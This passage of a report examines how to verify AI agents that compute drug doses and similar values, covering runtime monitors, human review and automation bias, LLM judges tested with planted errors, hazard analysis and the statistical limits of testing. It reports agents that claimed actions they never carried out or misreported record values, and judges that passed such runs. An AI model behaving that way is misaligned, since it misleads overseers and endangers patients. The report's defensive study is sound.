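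The monitor must switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. A robot that moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 m between checks, so the monitor has to take over at least 2.2 m from a wall. If a slippery floor might reduce the braking to 0.8 m/s², that distance rises to 2.7 m. When engineers know less about the floor, they have to make the monitor intervene earlier, which leaves the agent less room to work in.

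*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness for mobile robots with a monitor that recalculates the safe region as conditions change and chooses among several safe controllers. This leaves the unverified controller more freedom. In the paper's tests, the robot stayed safe when faults were injected and when a controller trained by imitation drove it.

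Automatic checks have shown their clearest real-world benefit in fighter aircraft, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. Auto GCAS automatically pulls up an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision. Pilots would have reason to distrust a system that often took over unnecessarily.

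This success is harder to repeat with drug doses. The ground is a hazard that a program can define exactly, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. A patient's safe region is much less certain, and the right fallback differs from patient to patient. The nearest equivalent to pulling up may be to continue the last rate a doctor confirmed and call a nurse. *GURU* adapts Simplex to less physical tasks by placing a rules engine between its agents and a validated solver. This can protect a calculation from an agent's arithmetic errors, but the rules still need correct inputs.

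### The right answer to the wrong question

Some errors pass every check on values and units because each number is correct. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies these errors in science and mathematics problems. The researchers' program repeats each step of a model's calculation and compares its value and unit with the model's. A step that uses an object's initial speed where the problem needs its final speed still passes, since both are speeds and the arithmetic is right. The researchers therefore trained a second model to judge whether each step suits the problem. On 100 longer mathematics problems, 21% of answers from a model that only ran Python code were wrong without any error message, compared with 5% for the full system. The unit check probably contributed little to this difference, because few problems of that kind involve physical units.

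Checking with a second reader and a second calculator would confirm the result of 25 mL/min for the man on dialysis, although the formula doesn't suit him. A beam model with the right loads but the wrong supports would also pass this kind of check.

Designers can add a rule for each such case once they know about it. The kidney calculator could refuse to run if the record lists dialysis, or if creatinine has risen by half since the day before. But such rules cover only situations someone foresaw, and only if the record states them in a form the program recognises. If a note says "Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays at the unit", a human or a model would have to recognise that it describes a dialysis schedule.

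## Can a person or a second model catch the errors that remain?

People and second models catch many errors, but they often miss wrong details that look plausible. In a hospital trial, doctors removed most of the unsupported statements from AI-drafted discharge papers but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. When six language models judged an agent's work on patient records, a majority flagged every tenfold dose error but only 35% of misreported values. Adding a reviewer helps much less if the reviewer tends to misread the same things as the agent.

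### What a signature assumes

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor, nurse or pharmacist to approve what a model has written. Unlike most automatic checks, a person can recognise that a kidney formula doesn't suit a man on dialysis. This approval also settles who is responsible. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a paper on health workers' use of generative AI, puts the duty to verify entirely on the clinician.

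This safeguard works only if the reviewer has enough time. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency doctors took a median of 32 seconds to complete a note from an AI draft and 69.5 seconds to write one themselves. Thirty-two seconds is long enough to read a short note but not to look up every value in it. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors deleted the false description, and the least experienced left it in.

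The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the agent. A pharmacist who sees only "weight 106 kg, clearance 56 mL/min, full dose" can easily confirm the arithmetic but cannot tell that the 106 was in pounds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to check independently.

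Finally, errors have to be common enough to keep the reviewer looking for them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. The models had made something up in 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of these inventions, or about one per 155 sentences, could have affected the patient's care. Mistakes this rare give a reader little reason to check every line. The style of the notes doesn't reveal the mistakes either. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, AI-drafted notes read fluently but can leave out or invent things that would change a patient's care.

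### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias's size. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

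| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages would not apply directly to a real product, which should be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. But rarer errors might not be easier to catch, because a longer run of correct suggestions could build more trust.

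Training does not remove the bias either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. Physicians whose GPT-4o advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice. Asking the model to explain itself may not help, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

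Reviewers may also overestimate the safety of what they review. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the replies contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, yet they sent 35–45% of the faulty ones unedited.

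Results from a real clinic are more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were indistinguishable from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its assessments. But comparing whole sets of notes would be unlikely to reveal that a doctor occasionally accepted a wrong value.

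### Discharge papers from a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that recorded which of a model's errors doctors removed in ordinary work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have discharge papers either assembled from a standard template or drafted by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The model made all the errors in its drafts, and none were planted.

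| Error in the AI drafts | Found | Caught by the doctors | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The doctors had just treated the child, so they could check the unsupported statements against their own memory of what had happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that was in the notes. For example, "MS" can stand for morphine sulphate or magnesium sulphate, and either name looks normal in a list of medicines.

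The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that tracked only how often they made changes would have concluded that they were reviewing carefully. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the signed versions instead, which reveals the errors left uncorrected. None of the discrepancies in the 117 final records was seriously consequential, so the trial shows which errors remain after a doctor's review, but not that they harmed anyone. With only 22 errors of each kind, it also can't give precise rates.

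### Pharmacists working with a model

The best evidence for joint review comes from Singapore. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, wrote 40 patient cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties and added 91 prescribing errors based on ones recorded at their own hospital. A panel of experienced pharmacists and physicians judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm, 48 moderate harm and 14 little or none.

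Six pharmacists reviewed one set of cases alone and a different set with comments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least a day apart. They had about 12 minutes per case. To get credit for an error, they had to identify the problem and propose a safe remedy.

The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone, the model found 51% alone, and the pharmacists using the model found 61%. For errors that could cause serious harm, the model alone found 52% and the pharmacists using it found 66%. Ong and colleagues describe that 66% as one and a half times the pharmacists' own result, which implies that pharmacists alone found about 44%. With only six pharmacists, the overall differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

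Even together, the pharmacists and the model missed a third of the serious errors. They also missed more errors than expected if their oversights were unrelated. In that case, the chance of both missing an error would be 0.54 × 0.49, or about 26%, so a pair that used everything either of them noticed would find about 74%. The pair actually found 61%, so they tended to miss the same errors, or the pharmacists rejected some of the model's correct comments.

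The pharmacists found 52% of wrong dosing regimens alone but only 43% with the model's help. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had not been trained specifically on current dosing guidelines, and that wrong AI predictions have also been found to make radiologists less accurate. A hospital that adopted this model because of its average result could therefore get worse at catching wrong dosing regimens.

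The study also differs from the review of an agent's work because the prescriptions with errors came from people, and the model gave a second opinion on them. A pharmacist who reviews an agent's prescription has no second opinion unless somebody adds another reviewer.

### Language models as judges

That other reviewer could be a second model, which doesn't tire and can check every action. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this by fault injection. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs in which an agent looked up results, recorded measurements or ordered drugs and tests on a simulated hospital record system. He made 416 copies, each with one planted error, and had six open models judge the faulty and correct versions separately. A program with fixed rules also checked every run, for example for the right patient, the right dose and any required laboratory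 test.

The table gives the results when the judges saw the agent's tool calls, its reasoning and the data the record system had returned.

| Planted error | Faulty runs | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Right number, wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
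| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Reported value differs from the record | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| All | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

The judges also flagged 6% of the correct runs on average, with individual models ranging from 1% to 14%.

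The judges were worst at detecting a reported value that differed from the record, which this report calls a reading error. They sometimes noticed the difference but passed the run anyway. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations that judges gave for passing a run, and nine acknowledged that the value contradicted the record. An instruction to fail any run with such a mismatch might therefore help, and so would the source link described earlier.

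The information given to the judges mattered more than Ghafouri's instructions to them. Given only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and about the same share of faulty ones, so their verdicts did not help tell the two apart. Access to the record system's data made the largest difference for misreported values. Adding the agent's reasoning then reduced detection of these errors by 18 percentage points, which suggests that judges, like doctors, may do better without the agent's justification for its answer.

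Medical training did not make a model a safer judge. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 trained further on medical material, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none.

A combined test, which flagged a run if either the rule-based program or a majority of the six judge models did, caught 97% of the planted errors. The two methods complement each other well, since the judges caught every wrong code and the program caught none. This result is probably optimistic, because Ghafouri used the same program to select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them, and because a hospital's tasks would be less uniform. Larger commercial models might judge better than these six.

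Here too, most warnings would be false if errors were rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Staff who already override most warnings from infusion pumps could soon override these too.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of cases, and a reviewer misses 20% of the errors. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, 0.4% of cases (2% × 20%) get through with an error. Now suppose the reviewer shares the agent's misreading in half of the faulty cases, perhaps because both see 106 with no unit and assume kilograms. The reviewer cannot catch any of these errors, which affect 1% of all cases. If the reviewer misses 20% of the other errors, 1.2% of cases get through with an error, three times as many as before.

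Adding reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. The table shows how many errors remain in 10,000 cases if each reviewer misses 20% of the errors that are not shared.

| Reviewers | No shared misreadings | All share half of the agent's misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| One | 40 | 120 |
| Two | 8 | 104 |
| Three | 2 | 101 |

Ghafouri's judges show the same effect. If six judges each caught 84% of errors independently, at least four of them would flag about 94% of the faulty runs. The actual majority caught 87%, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. When the average judge catches fewer than half of the errors of some kind, as with misreported values, a majority vote usually catches even fewer.

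A person can also make the same errors as a model if both rely on the same faulty source. A pharmacist who reads only the agent's summary takes on every misreading in it. A different model that reads the original record would share fewer of those errors, and a nurse who weighs the patient again would share almost none.

### Designing a review that works

The simplest improvement is to show the reviewer the source before the agent's proposal. A pharmacist could read the kidney patient's record, enter his weight and creatinine, and estimate a dose before seeing the agent's suggestion. Software can then compare the pharmacist's numbers with the agent's. None of the studies above tested this order directly, but it lets the reviewer make a first estimate without the kind of suggestion that misled Dratsch's radiologists. Alternatively, the doctor can do the work and the model can check it, which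 also keeps the first reading independent. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* favours this arrangement for clinical notes, partly because doctors who only correct a model's notes may lose the skill of writing them.

An independent reading takes time, so hospitals would have to reserve it for actions that could do serious harm. A pharmacist with eight hours for 1,000 orders has about 29 seconds for each. If 100 are for drugs such as injected opioids or chemotherapy, and automatic checks handle the rest, the pharmacist has almost five minutes for each of the 100. Hospitals should select these orders by drug and route, because an agent that has misread a patient's weight may not report low confidence or flag the dose as unusual.

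Reviewers also need help finding omissions, which are hard to notice because the missing text isn't there to check. *CARE* (2026) describes software that marks sentences in a patient's record that a model-written summary may have wrongly left out. In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the share of real omissions found rose from 50% to 79% with the marks. That measure counts an omission as found if the software marked it, even if the clinician did nothing about it, so the gain in finished summaries could be smaller. But all three clinicians found more omissions themselves when they had the marks.

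A hospital can measure how well its review works by planting errors in the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. The harness must block the planted orders so that none reaches a patient. The hospital should plant several kinds of error and report each separately. In the discharge trial, the doctors caught 24 of 44 errors (55%) overall, but they usually removed the erroneous statements and usually missed the abbreviations. A hospital needs the rate for each kind of error before it starts withdrawing physicians' review in stages.

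Planted errors also keep reviewers alert, because they find errors often enough to keep looking. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags for the same reasons. The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones, because reviewers who see only tenfold overdoses will learn to look for those and may still approve an incorrect weight of 106 kg.

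## How much testing would justify relying on an agent?

The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the agent's dangerous errors have to be and on what else could stop them. An agent that makes no errors in 300 representative cases probably has an error rate below 1%. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 by testing alone would take about 300,000 cases without an error, and someone would have to establish the correct answer for each. A few thousand cases can be enough if a separate safeguard catches most of the agent's errors and doesn't fail for the same reasons.

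### Deciding what to test for

A hospital first has to decide which actions would be dangerous, a task engineers call hazard analysis. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe commands and their causes, including cases where no part has broken. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps, in which analysts list the losses and hazards to prevent, diagram what controls what, identify the unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about.

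The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe. A controller can fail to give a needed command, give a dangerous one, give a command at the wrong time, or let a command run for too long or too short a time. The table applies these categories to the agent from the first example, which has to give a child 0.2 mL of a painkiller.

| Type | Unsafe command | What to put in the tests |
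|---|---|---|
| Dangerous: dose too high | The agent orders 2 mL | Results that give both milligrams and millilitres |
| Dangerous: dose repeated | The pump delivers 0.2 mL but its reply gets lost, and the agent orders the dose again | Lost and delayed replies |
| Wrong time | The agent gives the 2 p.m. dose at 6 p.m. | Slow tools, wrong times in the record |
| Withheld | The agent gives nothing because a search for allergies returned an error | Missing values, failed tools |
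| Wrong duration | An infusion continues after the doctor has cancelled it | Orders that change partway through |

Analysts then turn each unsafe command into a rule. For example, the agent must stop an infusion as soon as the doctor cancels it.

The last step is to look for causes. The agent may order 2 mL because the record is wrong, because it misread a correct record, or because it found no weight and assumed one. The design may also omit information the agent needs, such as the unit of the calculator's result. Leveson and Thomas also describe information that is correct but misleading. When an aircraft's wheels lock on landing, a sensor correctly reports zero wheel speed although the aircraft is still moving. The creatinine of the man on dialysis is similarly misleading.

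Leveson and Thomas consider their four types of unsafe command provably complete. However, analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous, and they may overlook one, such as dialysis. The method also doesn't estimate how often an unsafe command will occur. It treats a command as unsafe even if a safeguard would probably stop it, because the safeguard could fail.

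### Applying this to agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to agents that call tools. Its example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting and reveals the user's medical appointment in its email to colleagues. The paper turns the resulting safety requirements into rules that a program outside the agent would enforce by blocking some actions, requiring others, allowing some without asking, and referring the rest to the user. For a dosing agent, the program could block a second dose within four hours, require a reading from the pump after every command, and ask a nurse when a child's weight has changed sharply.

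Doshi and colleagues checked their rules in a formal model by searching every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found a way to leak private data when the rules were left out, but found none when they were included. The result depends on correctly labelled data, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. They also argue for agents with one narrow task, because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

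*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating agents as safety engineers already treat people. Engineers assume that people will make mistakes and design the surrounding system to prevent, detect or limit those mistakes. The paper takes twelve common causes of human error and suggests an equivalent for each in agents. For example, the equivalent of fatigue is a task that needs more text than the model can process. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often these causes matter.

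Bellay and colleagues point out that a small change in a model's input can greatly change its output. A nurse who calculates the right dose for a child weighing 20.0 kg will almost certainly get it right for one weighing 20.1 kg. An agent's correct answer is weaker evidence than the nurse's that it will get a similar case right, so a test set for agents needs many nearly identical cases.

### Building the test set

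One way to build such cases is to take a real one and change one thing at a time. The kidney example, with a weight of 48 kg and a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, could produce these variants:

| Change | What the agent receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same facts in a different order | 25 mL/min |
| Unit | Weight of 106 lb | 25 mL/min |
| Date | The only creatinine value is a year old | Ask for a new blood test |
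| Missing value | No weight | Ask for the weight |
| Conflicting values | 48 kg in one note, 84 kg in another from the same day | Report the conflict |
| Tool fault | The calculator returns 56 | Stop, or use a second calculator |
| Unsuitable formula | A note about dialysis | Refuse to use the formula |

Testers should score each step separately, including the value, unit and date the agent read, the tool it chose, the inputs it entered and the action it took. If they score only the final answer, they will miss errors that cancel out and won't know which step needs repair.

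Testers should also run each case several times. If an agent fails a case in one of five runs on average, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, while ten independent runs have an 89% chance.

Errors need to be weighted by severity, but a weighted score can be misleading when the worst errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes six small errors of severity 1 in 300 cases and no tenfold errors. Its weighted score is 0.02 per case. But 300 cases cannot rule out a tenfold error rate of one in 100, and at a severity of 1,000 each, such errors would add 10 per case, which is 500 times the measured score. A report should therefore state the highest rate of severe errors that is consistent with the test results, even if the test found none.

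### Tidy tests and realistic ones

*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) assesses medical calculation more realistically than most tests, which give the model a short patient note and name the calculator to use. Its 118 tasks describe a clinical problem without naming a calculator. In one, a doctor wants to know how ill a patient with chest pain is, how likely a heart attack is, and whether the dye used in a heart scan could damage the kidneys. The agent must recognise that this calls for four scores, find the inputs in a database modelled on hospital records, look up the scoring rules and calculate the results. It can search the web and run code but has no ready-made calculators.

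The researchers tested 23 existing models and two CalcMate models that they had trained for such tasks. The table gives the models' average scores on three steps.

| Model | Needed calculators chosen | Inputs correctly retrieved | Calculated results correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 51.9% | 50.1% | 15.6% |
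| CalcMate-30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% |

CalcMate-30B retrieved more of the inputs than Claude Opus 4.5 but got far fewer results right, so a test of retrieval alone would have ranked CalcMate-30B first. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a valid final answer in every task, which shows that finishing a task is little evidence of getting it right. GPT-5 ran code only about once in 17 tasks and otherwise calculated without a tool.

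On the tidier MedCalc-Bench, four leading models with web search and code tools scored roughly 80–90% in February 2026, after Ye and colleagues corrected the answer key. Realism alone does not explain the gap between these scores and 34%. The two benchmarks tested different models, MedMCP-Calc draws on more than a thousand calculators instead of 55 popular ones, and the corrected key leaves out the cases on which Ye's recalculations disagreed, which were probably the hardest. A hospital that gave its agent a few tested calculators should do much better than 34%, but it could not assume that a score from tidy notes would hold on its own records.

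Zhu and colleagues published their paper at a conference in July 2026, again with results for 23 models, all now older than the best available. Newer models would probably score higher, so the scores are more useful for showing where agents fail than for predicting how often current agents fail.

### When the answer key is wrong

Test results can mislead if the answer key contains errors. Ye and colleagues found that at least 27% of MedCalc-Bench's original answers were wrong or impossible to calculate, using a method that a hospital could copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from the note and question five times, without seeing the original answer, and either calculated an answer or reported that the note didn't contain enough information. A new answer was accepted if at least four of the five runs agreed, with a small allowance for near matches. This happened in 887 of the 1,047 cases. Of these,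 220 had new answers that differed from the original by more than 5%, and 66 could not be calculated. One question, for example, asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Physicians recalculated 50 disputed cases, and their results matched the new answer in 37 and the original in 10. The new key is therefore better but still has errors, and five runs of one model can all misapply a scoring rule in the same way. Only one physician reviewed each case, so some of the remaining disagreements may be due to physician error.

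The faulty answer key had made the four leading models look 16 to 23 percentage points worse than they were. Training on it could also make models less accurate. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original answers and one on the new ones. On the physicians' 50 cases, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% late in training, compared with 51.9% for the other.

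Even a 1% error rate in the answer key is a problem for a safety test. In 3,000 cases, about 30 of the key's answers would be wrong, and a perfect agent would appear to fail those cases. An expert therefore has to review every apparent failure. Some apparent successes need review too, because an agent whose answer matches an error in the key is marked correct. The key should also include "cannot be determined" where that is the right answer, because otherwise an agent could get credit for inventing a weight that the case doesn't give.

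### What a clean test shows

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves reasonably possible, known as the 95% upper limit:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 300 cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%. An agent that failed in 1% of cases would pass this test about one time in 20. The table shows how quickly the number of cases needed grows as the limit falls, and how long a ward that gives 200 doses a day would take to produce them.

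| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 41 years |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would then need about 470 cases instead of 300 to support 1%.

The rule holds only if the cases are independent and representative of the agent's real work. Ten runs on each of 30 patients are not 300 independent cases, because an agent that misreads one patient's record may do so every time. The altered cases described earlier don't count either, since they are deliberately harder than ordinary work. A hospital therefore needs a random sample of its own orders to estimate how often the agent fails, and a separate set of altered cases to find out how it fails.

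Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence from a passed test. If a developer tests ten agents that each fail in 1% of cases, using 300 new cases for each, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. If the developer repairs an agent after a failure and tests it again on the same cases, the second result is weak evidence of how the agent will perform on new cases.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

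The classic version of this argument comes from aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

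They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate from its improvement. They applied this to data from an earlier experiment and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The other is to run several separately written programs and choose the output by vote. This works only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would require the same impractical amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about very low failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

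Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, whereas a dosing agent may handle a few hundred orders a day. If each test takes a minute, 1,000 copies of the agent can work through 300,000 past orders in five hours. But at five minutes per order, a pharmacist would need 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work, to determine the right answers. The hospital could instead use orders that its pharmacists have already approved, but some of those are wrong.

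### Three ways around the limit

Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot set a low enough limit for systems such as avionics, and asks whether the software itself has to be so reliable. It may not have to be if an independent layer can stop its errors. Suppose tests show that an agent orders an overdose in at most one case in 1,000 and that a separate safeguard misses at most one overdose in 100. If they fail independently, at most one dose in 100,000 is an overdose that gets through. This takes 3,000 clean cases for the agent and 300 planted overdoses for the safeguard, instead of 300,000 cases. (Confidence in the combined figure is at least 90% rather than 95%, because either limit could be wrong.)

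Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs also applies here. If one in ten of the agent's overdoses comes from a wrong weight that the safeguard also uses, about one dose in 9,000 is an overdose that the safeguard misses, eleven times as many as if the two failed independently. Small tests of safeguards also give weaker evidence than they seem to. The infusion pumps in Helsinki caught all 32 planted tenfold errors, but this shows only that they miss fewer than about 9% of such errors.

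Another way is to restrict the agent to a set of tasks small enough for testers to try every case. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) proposes a measure for this, the "zero-error horizon", which is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no errors. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication without tools was 126, because it multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126 correctly but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. Its horizon was only four digits when it had to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones.

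Testing every case finds isolated errors that a random sample would probably miss. The horizon also depends on how testers phrase the question. For one open model, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings, so Sato advises using the lowest value for safety-critical work. A calculator tool can remove the limit on multiplication if the agent calls it and copies the result correctly.

The measure only partly suits a dosing agent. Testers could try every weight from 3 to 80 kg in steps of 0.1 kg, in both kilograms and pounds, for each of ten drugs. That makes about 15,000 cases, which is feasible. But these tests would cover only one layout of the record, and nobody can list every way a doctor might write a note.

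The remaining option is to count evidence from outside the test. Engineers may have proved that the calculator is correct for every permitted input, or another hospital may have used the same agent with the same forms. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The outside evidence has to justify whatever part of the claim the tests don't. If tests support a failure rate of one in 1,000 and the claim is one in 100,000, the other evidence has to justify the remaining factor of 100. A proof about the calculator cannot do this, because it doesn't rule out misreadings.

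### When the model changes

A test result applies to the version tested. An update can raise a model's average score and still introduce errors that the old version didn't make. Sato's results for two open models show how this can happen. The larger model got 79.3% of multiplications up to 99 × 99 right, compared with 75.9% for the smaller one, but its zero-error horizon was only 15, compared with 20 for the smaller one. In MedMCP-Calc, one model's share of correct results rose from 7.4% to 7.9% when it was allowed to reason before answering, but the share of inputs it retrieved fell from 38% to 31%.

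After an update, the 3,000 clean cases are evidence about a model that the hospital no longer uses. Changing the agent's instructions, a tool's description or the layout of the record also makes those results out of date. The hospital should be able to keep the old version running until the new one has passed the tests. Rerunning the tests takes little work because the answer key already exists. But if developers tune each new version on the same cases, the cases stop being representative, so the hospital should keep them secret and regularly add new ones.

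### An outline safety case for a dosing agent

A safety case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and why that evidence is enough. Bellay and colleagues recommend this kind of argument for documenting an agent's actions, and it can also cover the whole system. Suppose the top claim is that, for one painkiller on one children's ward, fewer than one dose in 100,000 reaches a child at more than twice the amount the doctor intended. In this example, a separate program checks each order against the doctor's prescription and the child's weight, and blocks any dose more than 1.5 times what it should be.

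| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis covers the ways an overdose can happen | An STPA study by nurses, pharmacists and engineers | They may have overlooked a situation |
| The agent orders such an overdose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases | 3,000 clean cases drawn at random from the ward's orders | Errors in the answer key, or patients unlike those in the sample |
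| The separate program misses fewer than 1 in 100 of these | 300 planted overdoses, all blocked | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
| The agent and the program fail independently | The program takes the weight from the ward's scale, not from the agent | An old or wrong weight may reach both |
| The evidence applies to the version in use | A fixed version, with all tests repeated after any change | An unannounced change by the supplier |

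The assumption that the agent and the program fail independently is the weakest part of the argument. Testers can count each one's failures, but they would need to see many overdoses get past both to measure how often the two fail together. The best available evidence of independence comes from tracing each number to its source. If the program takes the child's weight from a scale that also fills in the record the agent reads, one faulty scale can give both the wrong weight. The ward could then require a nurse to weigh the child on a second scale before the first dose.

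The case also needs a claim about late or missed doses, because otherwise an agent that never gave a child any painkiller would satisfy the top claim.

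## What monitoring and rules apply once an agent is in use?

No single law or standard covers every agent that reads values and calls tools. In the United States and the European Union, the strictest duties apply to agents that count as medical devices. In the EU, they also apply to agents that count as safety components of some machines and networks. An agent that designs beams or advises a pharmacist can fall outside these rules. Its users then have to decide for themselves what to record and when to stop or retest it.

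### What to record and watch

A good log lets an engineer reconstruct how any dose was reached. For the man in the kidney example, it would hold his recorded weight (106 lb), the date and line of that entry, the converted weight of 48 kg, the calculator's version and raw output, the versions of the model and its instructions, the final order, and what the pharmacist did with it. The harness should write this log, because an agent that has misread a value will repeat the error in its summary.

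Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, distinguish three levels of monitoring: checks on a single case, such as for missing or inconsistent data; counts across a service, such as how often staff override the agent; and long-term surveillance for falling performance or differences between groups of patients. Their article is a viewpoint and reports no measurements, but the levels are useful because most warning signs have a harmless explanation that only another kind of record can rule out.

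| What to watch | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and units | Suddenly many weights in pounds | A new scale, which the agent reads correctly |
| Tool versions and outputs | Yesterday's inputs give a different result today | Somebody corrected the formula |
| Overrides | Staff reject fewer proposals | The agent has improved |
| Near misses | Staff report more errors caught in time | Staff have become better at reporting |
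| Planted errors | Reviewers catch fewer | The new planted errors are harder to spot |
| Kinds of case | More patients with failing kidneys | None needed, but the old test results may no longer apply |

Suppose pharmacists used to override 6% of an agent's orders and now override 2%. If they still catch 80% of the errors planted to test them, the agent has probably improved, but if they catch only 30%, they have probably stopped checking the orders carefully.

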